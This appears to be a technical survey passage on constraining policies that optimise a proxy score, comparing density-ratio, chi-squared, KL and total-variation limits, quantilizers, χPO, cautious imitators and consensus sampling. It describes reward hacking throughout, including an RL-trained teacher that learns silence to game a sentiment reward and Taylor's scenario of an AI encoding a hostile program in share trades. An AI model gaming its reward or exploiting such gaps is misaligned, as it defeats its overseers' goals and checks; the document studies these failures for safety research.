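Limiting a policy's largest density ratio, or its chi-squared divergence from the reference, gives a stronger guarantee than limiting its KL divergence, because the designer needs to assume less about the proxy's errors. However, these limits exclude more policies, including some harmless ones.

### One problem with different limits

Entropy-regularised policies, quantilizers and KL-penalised language models all solve versions of one problem:

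maximise E_π[U] subject to D(π, π₀) ≤ d,

where D measures distance from the reference and d is the limit. For a quantilizer, D is the largest density ratio and d is 1/q. If D is KL divergence, the solution is the exponentially tilted reference, and τ is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit, so a tighter limit means a higher temperature. An entropy-regularised policy is the special case with a uniform reference. Maximum-entropy inference turns the problem round. It fixes an average and minimises the KL divergence, which is why it leads to the same exponential form.

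Chi-squared divergence is the policy's average density ratio minus one:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1.

Total variation distance is half the sum of |π(a) − π₀(a)|, which equals the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

If no density ratio exceeds M, the average ratio can't either, so χ² is at most M − 1. KL divergence is at most ln(1 + χ²), because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. But a limit on KL divergence doesn't limit χ², and a limit on χ² doesn't cap the density ratio.

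### What the designer has to know

If no error is negative, a designer who caps the density ratio needs to know only the mean error under the reference, as with the quantilizer.

For chi-squared divergence, write the change in expected error as

E_π[c] − E_π₀[c] = Σ π₀(a) [π(a)/π₀(a) − 1] [c(a) − E_π₀[c]].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the product of the two brackets' root-mean-square sizes under the reference. These are √χ² and the standard deviation of the error, σ_c, so

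E_π[c] ≤ E_π₀[c] + σ_c √χ².

For KL divergence, the inequality behind the robust set of an entropy-regularised policy gives, for any positive number s,

E_π[c] ≤ s KL(π‖π₀) + s ln E_π₀[exp(c/s)].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Its last term is the extra term needed for a guarantee against one-sided errors. To use the inequality, the designer has to know the average of exp(c/s), which a single rare, large error can dominate.

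For total variation, moving a unit of probability can raise the expected error by at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors. The designer therefore needs to know the largest error on any action, including actions that the reference almost never takes.

In the four-plan example, the error has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.948 under the reference. These are the resulting bounds on expected error:

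| Limited quantity | Needed about the error under π₀ | Tilted policy, τ = 2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | Mean | 2.02 | 0.60 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Mean and variance | 2.05 | 4.16 |
| KL divergence, best s | Average of exp(c/s) | 2.36 | 16.0 |
| Total variation | Mean and full range | 5.30 | 28.5 |
| Actual expected error | | 2.02 | 0.60 |

The chi-squared bound is nearly exact for the tilted policy, whose χ² of 4.52 comes almost entirely from the exploit. It is loose for the quantilizer, whose χ² of 19 again comes mostly from plan 3.

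The KL bound depends heavily on s. For the tilted policy, the best s is about 6.75. Setting s to the policy's own temperature of 2 bounds the error at 16.7. This guarantees only that the true average, which is 0.09, is above −14.6.

The KL bound is as low as 2.36 because it uses the whole distribution of errors. Suppose the designer knows only that the error has a standard deviation of about 1. There could then be an action with a reference probability of one in a million and an error of 1,000. A policy with the same KL divergence as the tilted policy, 0.27 nats, could take this action 2.9% of the time and lose 29 on average. A policy with the same χ² as the tilted policy could lose at most 2.13.

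The chi-squared bound also covers proxies that underrate some actions, which the density-ratio bound does not. In Carey's setting, the proxy could overrate plan 3 and the exploit by 19.6 and still have an average error of 0.03, if hidden benefits made it underrate ordinary plans by up to 1. The standard deviation of those errors is 4.49, so the chi-squared bound for the quantilizer is 0.03 + 4.49 × √19 = 19.6, which equals its loss. But the designer would have to know that the variance was about 20 and not 0.9.

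This bound also fails when the errors have very heavy tails. The Pareto errors in the earlier example have infinite variance, so a limit on χ² does not bound the expected error. A cap on the density ratio still bounds it.

### The policies that each limit selects

The best policy under a chi-squared limit has the form

π(a) = π₀(a) max{0, [U(a) − λ]/β},

where β is the weight on half of χ² and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Above the threshold λ, the density ratio rises in a straight line with the score. Under a KL limit it rises exponentially, and in a quantilizer it jumps from 0 to 1/q.

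For the four plans, the best choice is β = 0.357, which puts the threshold at 1. The policy then drops plan 1 and chooses plan 2 with probability 70%, plan 3 with probability 27% and the exploit with probability 2.5%. Its true average is 1.72, compared with 1.33 for the best tilted policy and 2.54 for the best quantilizer. If the exploit's score doubled to 20 and the threshold stayed at 1, the exploit's probability would roughly double, to 5.2%. Under tilting at τ = 2, it would rise from 6.7% to 91%.

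A total-variation limit does much worse. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the best policy under such a limit makes an action more likely than the reference does only if that action maximises the proxy. If the policy raised the probability of any other action, moving a little of that added probability to a proxy-optimal action would increase the expected score without increasing the total variation, so the policy would not be the best one.

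Of the four plans, only the exploit maximises the proxy. With a limit of 0.1, the agent moves 0.1 of probability from plan 1 to the exploit, and its true average falls from 1.33 to −0.77. A looser limit lowers it further, and plans 2 and 3 become no more likely. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence for safety because a policy with finite KL divergence never takes an action that is impossible under the reference. A finite χ² divergence and a density-ratio cap also rule out such actions.

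### Pessimism about a learned score

A reward model is usually most accurate on the responses its training data cover. Pessimism means judging a policy by the worst value that the data leave plausible. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that a KL penalty is too weak to achieve this. Chi-squared divergence works better because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, it measures how far the reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's responses carries over to another policy's.

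Their illustration has four actions. With a thousand comparisons, a safe action has a reference probability of 0.5 and is worth 0.5, while two rare actions have a probability of 0.0005 each. One rare action is worth 1 and the other nothing. The fourth action has the remaining probability and is worth nothing. There is a 14% chance that no comparison includes either rare action. The learner then can't tell which of them is good and may give the high score to the wrong one.

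If that happens, a KL-penalised policy at τ = 0.072 takes the worthless rare action half the time, and its true average is 0.25. A higher temperature makes the policy take that action less often but shifts probability back to the fourth action, so the best average a KL penalty can achieve is 0.470. A chi-squared penalty can reach 0.499, almost as good as always taking the safe action. The gap is small in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate one in which the KL penalty fails at every temperature.

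Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by adding the density ratio to its logarithm. If scores span a range R, the largest density ratio is then at most about 1 + R/τ, up to a constant factor, whereas a KL penalty alone allows about exp(R/τ). At R/τ = 10, these expressions equal 11 and about 22,000.

The change also improves the guarantee. For any comparison policy π*, a suitably tuned χPO falls short of π*'s true value by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C = 1 + χ²(π*‖π₀). C is 1/0.049 ≈ 20.4 for a policy that always takes plan 3 and 1,000 for one that always takes the exploit. The guarantees for DPO and similar methods depend on the largest C of any policy the model might adopt, so they require enough data to judge the exploit even if the designer only wants to match plan 3.

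The guarantee assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices and that the trained model can represent the ideal policy. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of true rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer a guarantee of this kind for arbitrary preferences, since these may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

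They tested χPO with a 1-billion-parameter model on a summarisation task, with GPT-4o as the judge. At a penalty weight of 0.05, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline after one pass through the data and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. At a weight of 0.005, DPO's win rate fell to 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed above 50%. So χPO is much less sensitive to its settings. But at any given weight it applies the KL penalty plus another one, so part of the difference may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape. At their best settings, the two methods were about equal.

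### Pessimism at sampling time

A designer can also apply a chi-squared penalty without training the model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues draw a batch of responses, use their scores to estimate the threshold λ, and then draw again, accepting each response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. With a threshold of 1, this method would never accept plan 1, but would accept plan 2 one time in nine, plan 3 two times in nine and the exploit every time. It would need about 25 draws on average to accept one response.

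They prove that every method that samples and scores responses falls short of a comparison policy, in some cases, by at least a quarter of √C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses. Their pessimistic method matches this limit up to a constant factor. Best-of-n sampling generally can't, even with the ideal n, because its shortfall shrinks only with the two-thirds power of the error. Dividing the error by 1,000 divides the pessimistic method's bound by 1,000, but best-of-n's by only 100. Best-of-n comes close to the limit if the comparison policy has a small maximum density ratio.

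Extra draws make the pessimistic method more accurate without making it optimise harder, as with Sriraman and Block's sampled quantilizer. The pessimistic method's accuracy levelled off on the grade-school maths problems where best-of-n's eventually fell. The designer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on C and the reward model's error, which may both be unknown.

Later results are less favourable to chi-squared penalties. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, then lowers the score of any response whose features it predicts poorly. With up to 512 samples, this penalty resisted over-optimisation better than chi-squared sampling, and combining the two was about as stable as using the learned penalty alone. One likely reason is that distance from the reference is only a proxy for uncertainty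 about the score, since how rare a response is doesn't determine how hard it is to judge.

Spreading probability over several high-scoring candidates, without a chi-squared penalty, seems to help less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tested this on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. With 75 candidates per choice, it improved results only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

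### Proxies that correlate with the goal

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers pick a proxy because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour. They call U an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with V is r > 0 across the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less true reward than the reference policy. The definition allows U and V to differ by any amount in situations and actions that are rare under the reference policy.

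Let ΔU and ΔV be a policy's gains over the reference, and σ_U and σ_V the standard deviations of the two scores under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) [ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The proof puts both scores on a common scale and subtracts r times the true score from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument limits how much a policy can increase it.

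In the four-plan example, the correlation is only 0.25 because the exploit, though rare, accounts for much of the variation in both scores. For the chi-squared policy with β = 0.357, the theorem guarantees a true average of at least 1.53, which is better than the reference. For the quantilizer with q = 0.05, it guarantees only −3.6, but the actual average is 2.54, so a bound too low to guarantee improvement is not evidence of harm. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, for any r, there are cases where some policy improves both scores but the bound never rises above zero.

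The designer also needs a value for r and can't simply assume the worst. No policy's ΔU/σ_U can exceed √χ², so a designer who assumes r is close to zero will always find the reference policy safest. For a learned reward, r is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most ε times the variance of V.

### Actions or visits?

When an agent acts over many steps, χ² in this theorem compares how often two policies visit each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. KL penalties usually compare the probabilities of actions within each state. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and has a 1% chance at each step of leaving it for a bad one, where it stays. Raising that chance to 2% adds only 0.004 nats of KL per step but, with a discount factor of 0.99, raises the discounted share of time in the bad state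 from 50% to 66%.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward, whichever divergence it uses. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, however, penalizing action probabilities is equivalent to penalizing how often the model reaches each state and takes each action there.

They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments:

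- In a traffic simulator, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The optimiser stops a car on the on-ramp, so motorway traffic flows freely and the cars behind it wait forever.
- In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the goal is health, but the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
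- In language-model training, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the goal.
- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

The reference policies mostly imitated human drivers, government strategies or a standard insulin controller. These are the median true rewards over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method (higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands):

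| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Visits, KL | Visits, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

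Switching the penalty from actions to visits made the larger difference in the glucose and pandemic simulators, where penalties on actions brought essentially no improvement over the reference. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

The case for χ² over KL is weaker. χ² had a large advantage only in the grid world. In the language-model runs, the median win rate against the starting model was 52.8% with χ² and 51.5% with KL, although one of the five KL runs collapsed to 12% and none of the χ² runs did. When the visit penalty compared only states and ignored actions, the order reversed in two environments. In the pandemic simulator, KL scored −10.24, the best result there, and χ² scored −10.68. In traffic, χ² barely beat the reference, at −2.18.

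Estimating visits is also harder than comparing action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and used its output to estimate the density ratio. They had to clip that estimate to keep training stable, which matters most for χ² because it uses the ratio itself and not its logarithm. They also chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not do. However, the visit and χ² penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights.

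## What if the reference behaviour is only a learned guess?

A KL limit keeps a policy close to its reference, but in language-model training the reference is a model trained to imitate people. A policy can stay close to that model and still do things those people would never do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is a serious weakness if the optimiser is capable and the reference model imitates people as an ideal Bayesian would.

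### Close to the model, far from the people

The trusted policy is the way the people being imitated act. The designer needs to trust it only to avoid the particular outcomes that matter. Training an imitator makes KL(trusted‖model) small, so the model gives reasonable probability to the things people do, but it can still give a little probability to things they never do.

Suppose the traders in the four-plan example never take the exploit and choose the other plans in the ratio 700 : 250 : 49. A model with the reference probabilities used so far would imitate them very well, with KL(trusted‖model) at only 0.001 nats. The tilted policy at τ = 2 is 0.27 nats from the model, but its divergence from the traders is infinite because it takes the exploit 6.7% of the time and they never do. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small divergences don't guarantee that the third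 is small.

A quantilizer has the same problem. At q = 0.05, its expected cost is at most twenty times the model's. The model's expected cost is 0.03, while the traders' is zero.

### How an optimiser can use the imitator's doubt

A Bayesian imitator keeps a list of hypotheses about how people act, weights them by how well they have predicted so far, and averages their predictions. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised version called Solomonoff induction, in which every computer program that makes predictions is a hypothesis. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

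Suppose an event E has never happened before. For every program on the list, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts actions that score highly on the proxy U. No data from before E can distinguish the two, so if the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original when E happens. The imitator therefore gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight at that point to programs that predict high-scoring actions, even if people would never take them.

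This is the main step in their Theorem 1. Write ξ for the imitator, h for the history so far and K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. For any value v below the highest achievable expected score, some policy π scores above v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h)) + d.

The constant d covers the instructions for searching and switching, and v can be chosen to make vξ(h) simple. (The published statement divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, so its bound is about twice as large.) If Δ is 100 bits, a total budget of 69 nats is enough for the agent to pursue the proxy near-optimally for the rest of its life.

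The budget can last that long because the policy's switch adds to the divergence only once. Suppose an imitator gives weight 0.999 to an ordinary teacher who leaves one reply in ten blank, and 0.001 to a teacher who never says anything. A policy that stays silent for 100 replies has a divergence of 230 nats from the ordinary teacher. Its divergence from the imitator never exceeds ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, because after a few blank replies the imitator assigns a high probability to more of them.

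An agent that samples from the imitator would rarely show such behaviour. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival. The danger in Theorem 1 comes from adding an optimiser, which searches for the unlikely behaviours that score well.

A quantilizer's cap on the density ratio allows less of this than a KL limit does. But every density ratio in the proof of Theorem 1 also stays below 2^Δ, so a quantilizer with a small enough q is not protected either.

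### Why more data helps so slowly

More training data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but the bound doesn't depend directly on the amount of data. More data helps the bound only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe and K(E) rises. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest in their second month of life.

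They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "it is now step T". However long the agent has been running, some later step number, such as a large power of two, has a very short description.

That step might lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, so the result doesn't guarantee an opportunity soon. But simple events may be common enough in practice. For example, an agent that has run for a billion steps will soon reach step 2³⁰. Cohen and colleagues also point out that self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

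### A teacher who learns to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, with no further fine-tuning. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference for the teacher's policy.

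The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. When the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. So the team built a policy network that could not exceed a total KL budget for each conversation. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10 nats, but the team discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward.

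The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation's 256 tokens. They used most of their 20 nats in the first few turns, after which staying silent used few more. The 10-nat agents didn't have enough nats to force silence every time, but they used nearly all of them trying and had moderate success.

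GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. These are the shares won by the first agent named:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The team also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long, with the same total budget. Empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though a smaller divergence per token might be expected to make the teacher more normal.

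A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent's behaviour was further from the people's than from the model's. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Runs of blank lines may also be more common in internet text than repeated silence is among real teachers.

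They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't verify one part of the theory, that near-optimal policies are simple *because* they are optimal. Silence is simple anyway, and it happened to score well. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an optimiser can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small penalty, but it doesn't show that a language model assigns much probability to sophisticated pursuit of a score.

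### Does the theory apply to language models?

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so no real model carries it out. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that well-trained language models approximate its predictions, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues the opposite. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critique of the theory, points out that any predictor favours simplicity by some measure, so finding this bias in neural networks is only a starting point.

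The theorem requires the model to give appreciable weight to "act normally until something new happens, then maximise the score". A real model might give this far less weight than Solomonoff induction does. Cohen and colleagues reply that their idealised learner represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry people who build increasingly careful learners.

Training also has to find the policy. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this in an artificial world, using models with up to 85 million parameters and mostly no KL penalty. When too few groups of attempts were likely to include a success with a rare action, the model kept its old behaviour. Above a threshold, it learned the action and applied it widely. So if a model almost never produces a behaviour by chance, training may not find it, even if the KL penalty for it would be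 small. Blank replies are easy to produce by chance. If they are also the solution closest to the original model, the bias towards nearby solutions that Shenfeld and colleagues found in reinforcement learning would favour them.

Newer models can also exploit a score despite a KL penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all led to similar reward hacking, according to a stronger judge. The result doesn't show that imperfect imitation caused the penalty to fail.

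### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed for imitation alone in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps every hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

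Suppose two hypotheses about the traders remain. One gives the four plans probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 and 0, and the other 0.70, 0.25, 0.049 and 0.001. The cautious imitator uses the lower probability for each plan, which gives 0.70, 0.25, 0.049 and 0, and asks for help the remaining one time in a thousand. Because it gives plan 4, the exploit, zero probability, no policy with a finite divergence from it can take that plan. Ignoring the requests for help, tilting at τ = 2 now gives a true average of 1.54 instead of 0.09, and as τ falls, the policy settles on plan 3.

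The guarantee follows directly from taking the minimum. If the true description of the people, μ, is among the remaining hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than μ does. Therefore

KL(π‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π‖μ),

and any policy within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people. If μ starts with weight w, the probability that it always stays among the remaining hypotheses is at least 1 − α/w. With w at one in a million and α at one in a hundred million, that is 99%.

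Safety therefore depends on having the true description on the list from the start and choosing α well below its weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can't offer general guidance on estimating that weight, and they concede that the list often won't include an exact description of a person.

### How often would it have to ask?

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is at most

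A α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of actions. Questions must therefore become rarer, but the bound is enormous. With four actions and the values of w and α above, it is about 10³².

The paper's toy example did much better. An imitator helped a travel agent recommend restaurants to three fussy clients, starting with 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's choices. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. However, the starting hypotheses included the true one, and the clients' tastes never changed.

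The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was less optimistic about harder cases. In the comments on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post about this imitator, he imagined many bad hypotheses that predict correctly until some critical decision. If they go wrong at different times, the imitator might have to ask once for each. Cohen replied that ordinary observations would usually rule out many hypotheses at once.

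Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, sketched a method in which the number of questions depends on the ratio of the bad hypotheses' total weight to the weight of the true one. Christiano thought this ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, since a 100-bit difference between trillion-bit models would be unsurprising. He also worried that the same ratio would multiply the computation needed to run the imitator. Cohen expected the true description to be simpler than a treacherous one, because a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. Their disagreement is about what learned models are like, so the theorem can't resolve it.

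Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reach a related guarantee with a different method. Their agent asks a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and assumes advice carries over between similar situations. Its average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of asking both tend to zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible. But if it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, their bound on the average shortfall falls by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in running time.

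### Requiring several models to agree

Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute the cautious imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because every model in the collection might miss the same possibility.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a method that developers can run today. It uses k models, at least s of which are safe, and works without identifying the safe ones. In each round, it draws a response from a random model and computes the probability that each of the k models gives that response. It accepts the response with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe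 response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

Suppose two models choose among the four plans with the original reference probabilities, and a third always chooses the exploit. Picking a model at random would lead to the exploit 33% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 5, consensus sampling chooses it 0.2% of the time and gives no answer 3% of the time. If a designer used consensus sampling's output as a reference, any policy within b nats of it would be within b + ln R nats of the safe models' average.

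Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. One of the three sources hid a credit-card number in its pictures. The method never returned any of those pictures, and with R = 4 it always gave an answer. The test was easy because the source hiding the number gave all its probability to one picture each time. Long texts are harder, because even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same text, and the method would then rarely answer.

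### Human, uniform and learned references

The choice of reference matters a great deal in the four-plan example. These are the results of tilting at τ = 2:

| Reference | Exploit's reference probability | Exploit's tilted probability | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 94% | −18.7 |
| Learned model | 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.09 |
| The traders themselves | 0 | 0 | 1.54 |

A uniform reference needs no data about people, but its results depend on how someone lists the options. The traders are the best reference here, but calculating a KL divergence from them requires knowing their probabilities. A quantilizer can use samples instead, so a designer could collect many real plans from the traders and pick at random from the best 5%, for a true average of 2.98. This takes people's time, and it can't produce a plan that none of them would propose.

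A human reference also has to be good at the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that if the reference performs poorly, staying close to it limits performance, while loosening the penalty lets the agent exploit the score again. Cohen and colleagues likewise expect their remedy to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. People can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps towards it.

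A learned reference can preserve bad behaviour as well as good. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the reference sometimes gives bad responses, the policy that maximises the penalised score does too, and making those responses any rarer lowers the score. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a case where training would have reduced reward hacking on its own, but raising the KL weight to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

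Some researchers therefore build the caution into the score. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty helped considerably with an ordinary reward model, but the policy did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic about unfamiliar responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead steers training towards solutions where small changes to the policy barely affect the objective, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This method outperformed a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments. Neither approach requires the reference to imitate people accurately, but both require the reward model to be accurate, or at least suitably pessimistic, about the responses that training reaches.

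## Do the limits hold over many decisions?

The limits hold over a series of decisions if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision. If harm can come from a combination of decisions, an agent can stay within the limit on every decision and still make the harmful combination far more likely.

Suppose an agent faces the four plans a hundred times and quantilizes each time with q = 0.05. Its expected total error is 100 × 0.6 = 60, which is twenty times the reference's total of 3, so the bound is the same as for a single decision. But the agent has an 87% chance of taking the exploit at least once, compared with 9.5% for the reference. A designer who can't tolerate even one crash has to choose q based on the whole series of decisions.

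### How ratios and divergences build up

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so density ratios multiply. If an agent makes n independent choices with a ratio of up to 1/q each, some sequences can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the reference. At q = 0.05, ten choices allow a ratio of about ten trillion.

To keep the ratio for a sequence of a hundred choices at 20, the agent would need q = 20^(−1/100) ≈ 0.97 for each choice. It could then discard only the worst 3% of the reference distribution each time, which raises the true average for the four plans from 1.327 to 1.337.

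KL divergence adds up instead of multiplying. By the chain rule, the divergence between two policies' whole histories is

KL(histories) = Σₜ E_π[KL(π(·|hₜ)‖π₀(·|hₜ))],

where hₜ is the history up to step t. The randomness of the world cancels out because both policies face the same world. The tilted policy at τ = 2 has a divergence of 0.27 nats per choice, so a hundred choices come to 27 nats.

Small departures from the reference can add up over many decisions. Suppose the reference buys or sells one share every minute with equal probability, while a policy buys 55% of the time. No trade becomes more than 1.1 times as likely, and each adds about 0.005 nats of divergence. After 10,000 trades, the divergence totals 50 nats and the policy has bought about 1,000 more shares than it has sold. The reference's purchases and sales would rarely differ by more than 300. Total divergence also mattered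 in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, where longer conversations with a smaller divergence per token did not make the teacher more normal.

### One game or two?

Taylor gave an example in which quantilizing two decisions separately differs from quantilizing them together. In each of two games, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The reference picks both numbers uniformly at random.

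If the agent quantilizes each game at q = 12.5%, both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. The reference produces such a pair one time in 64. If all the harm comes from these pairs, the agent's expected harm is 64 times the reference's.

If the agent instead quantilizes the pair at 12.5%, it picks uniformly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These include the harmful pairs, but each pair is only 8 times as likely as under the reference, so the expected harm is 8 times as high. The average total score falls from 1.875 to 1.667. Quantilizing each game at 35.4% would also make any pair at most 8 times as likely, but with a slightly lower average total of 1.646.

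The loss in performance from this protection grows with the number of games. With a hundred games, quantilizing the whole series at 12.5% would average about 0.55 per game, barely above the reference's 0.5. Quantilizing each game separately would average 0.94, but would allow a ratio of 8¹⁰⁰ for the series.

Carey's experiments ranked whole episodes in this way, which in theory keeps the cost bound at 1/q for each episode. But his networks learned to copy one action at a time, so small errors could build up.

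### Trades that spell out a program

Taylor showed that it can be dangerous to assume that costs are additive, meaning that the cost of a series of choices is the sum of a separate cost for each choice. A designer might make this assumption to avoid the drawback above, because each term would then be at most 1/q times its reference value, and so would the sum.

In her example, an AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the reference does each with probability 50%. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. The AI could choose its trades so that the file contains the source code of a hostile AI.

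Each choice is at most twice as likely as under the reference, so under the additive assumption this AI does at most twice as much harm. But the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The additive assumption removes the protection because no single trade causes any harm.

Taylor noted that independent quantilization would not lead to this outcome and suspected that it is usually safe. She left as an open problem how to find a constraint that would allow it while ruling out the AI that writes the program.

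Her reassurance depends on the agent scoring each trade separately. Suppose instead that a trade's score includes its long-run consequences, and that the proxy would be very high if the hostile program ran. With q = 0.5 and two equally likely options, a quantilizer always takes the higher-scoring one. It would then maximise the proxy at every step and could write the program one trade at a time.

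### Quantilal control

Kosoy extended quantilization to finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each next state depends only on the current state and action. She assumed the proxy overrates each state s by an unknown amount c(s) ≥ 0, and that this error averages at most k over the states the reference visits. The average is discounted, so earlier visits count for more.

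Let Z(s) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s, and Z₀(s) the reference's share. A policy is quantilal if it maximises the worst-case value

E_Z[U] − k · max Z(s)/Z₀(s).

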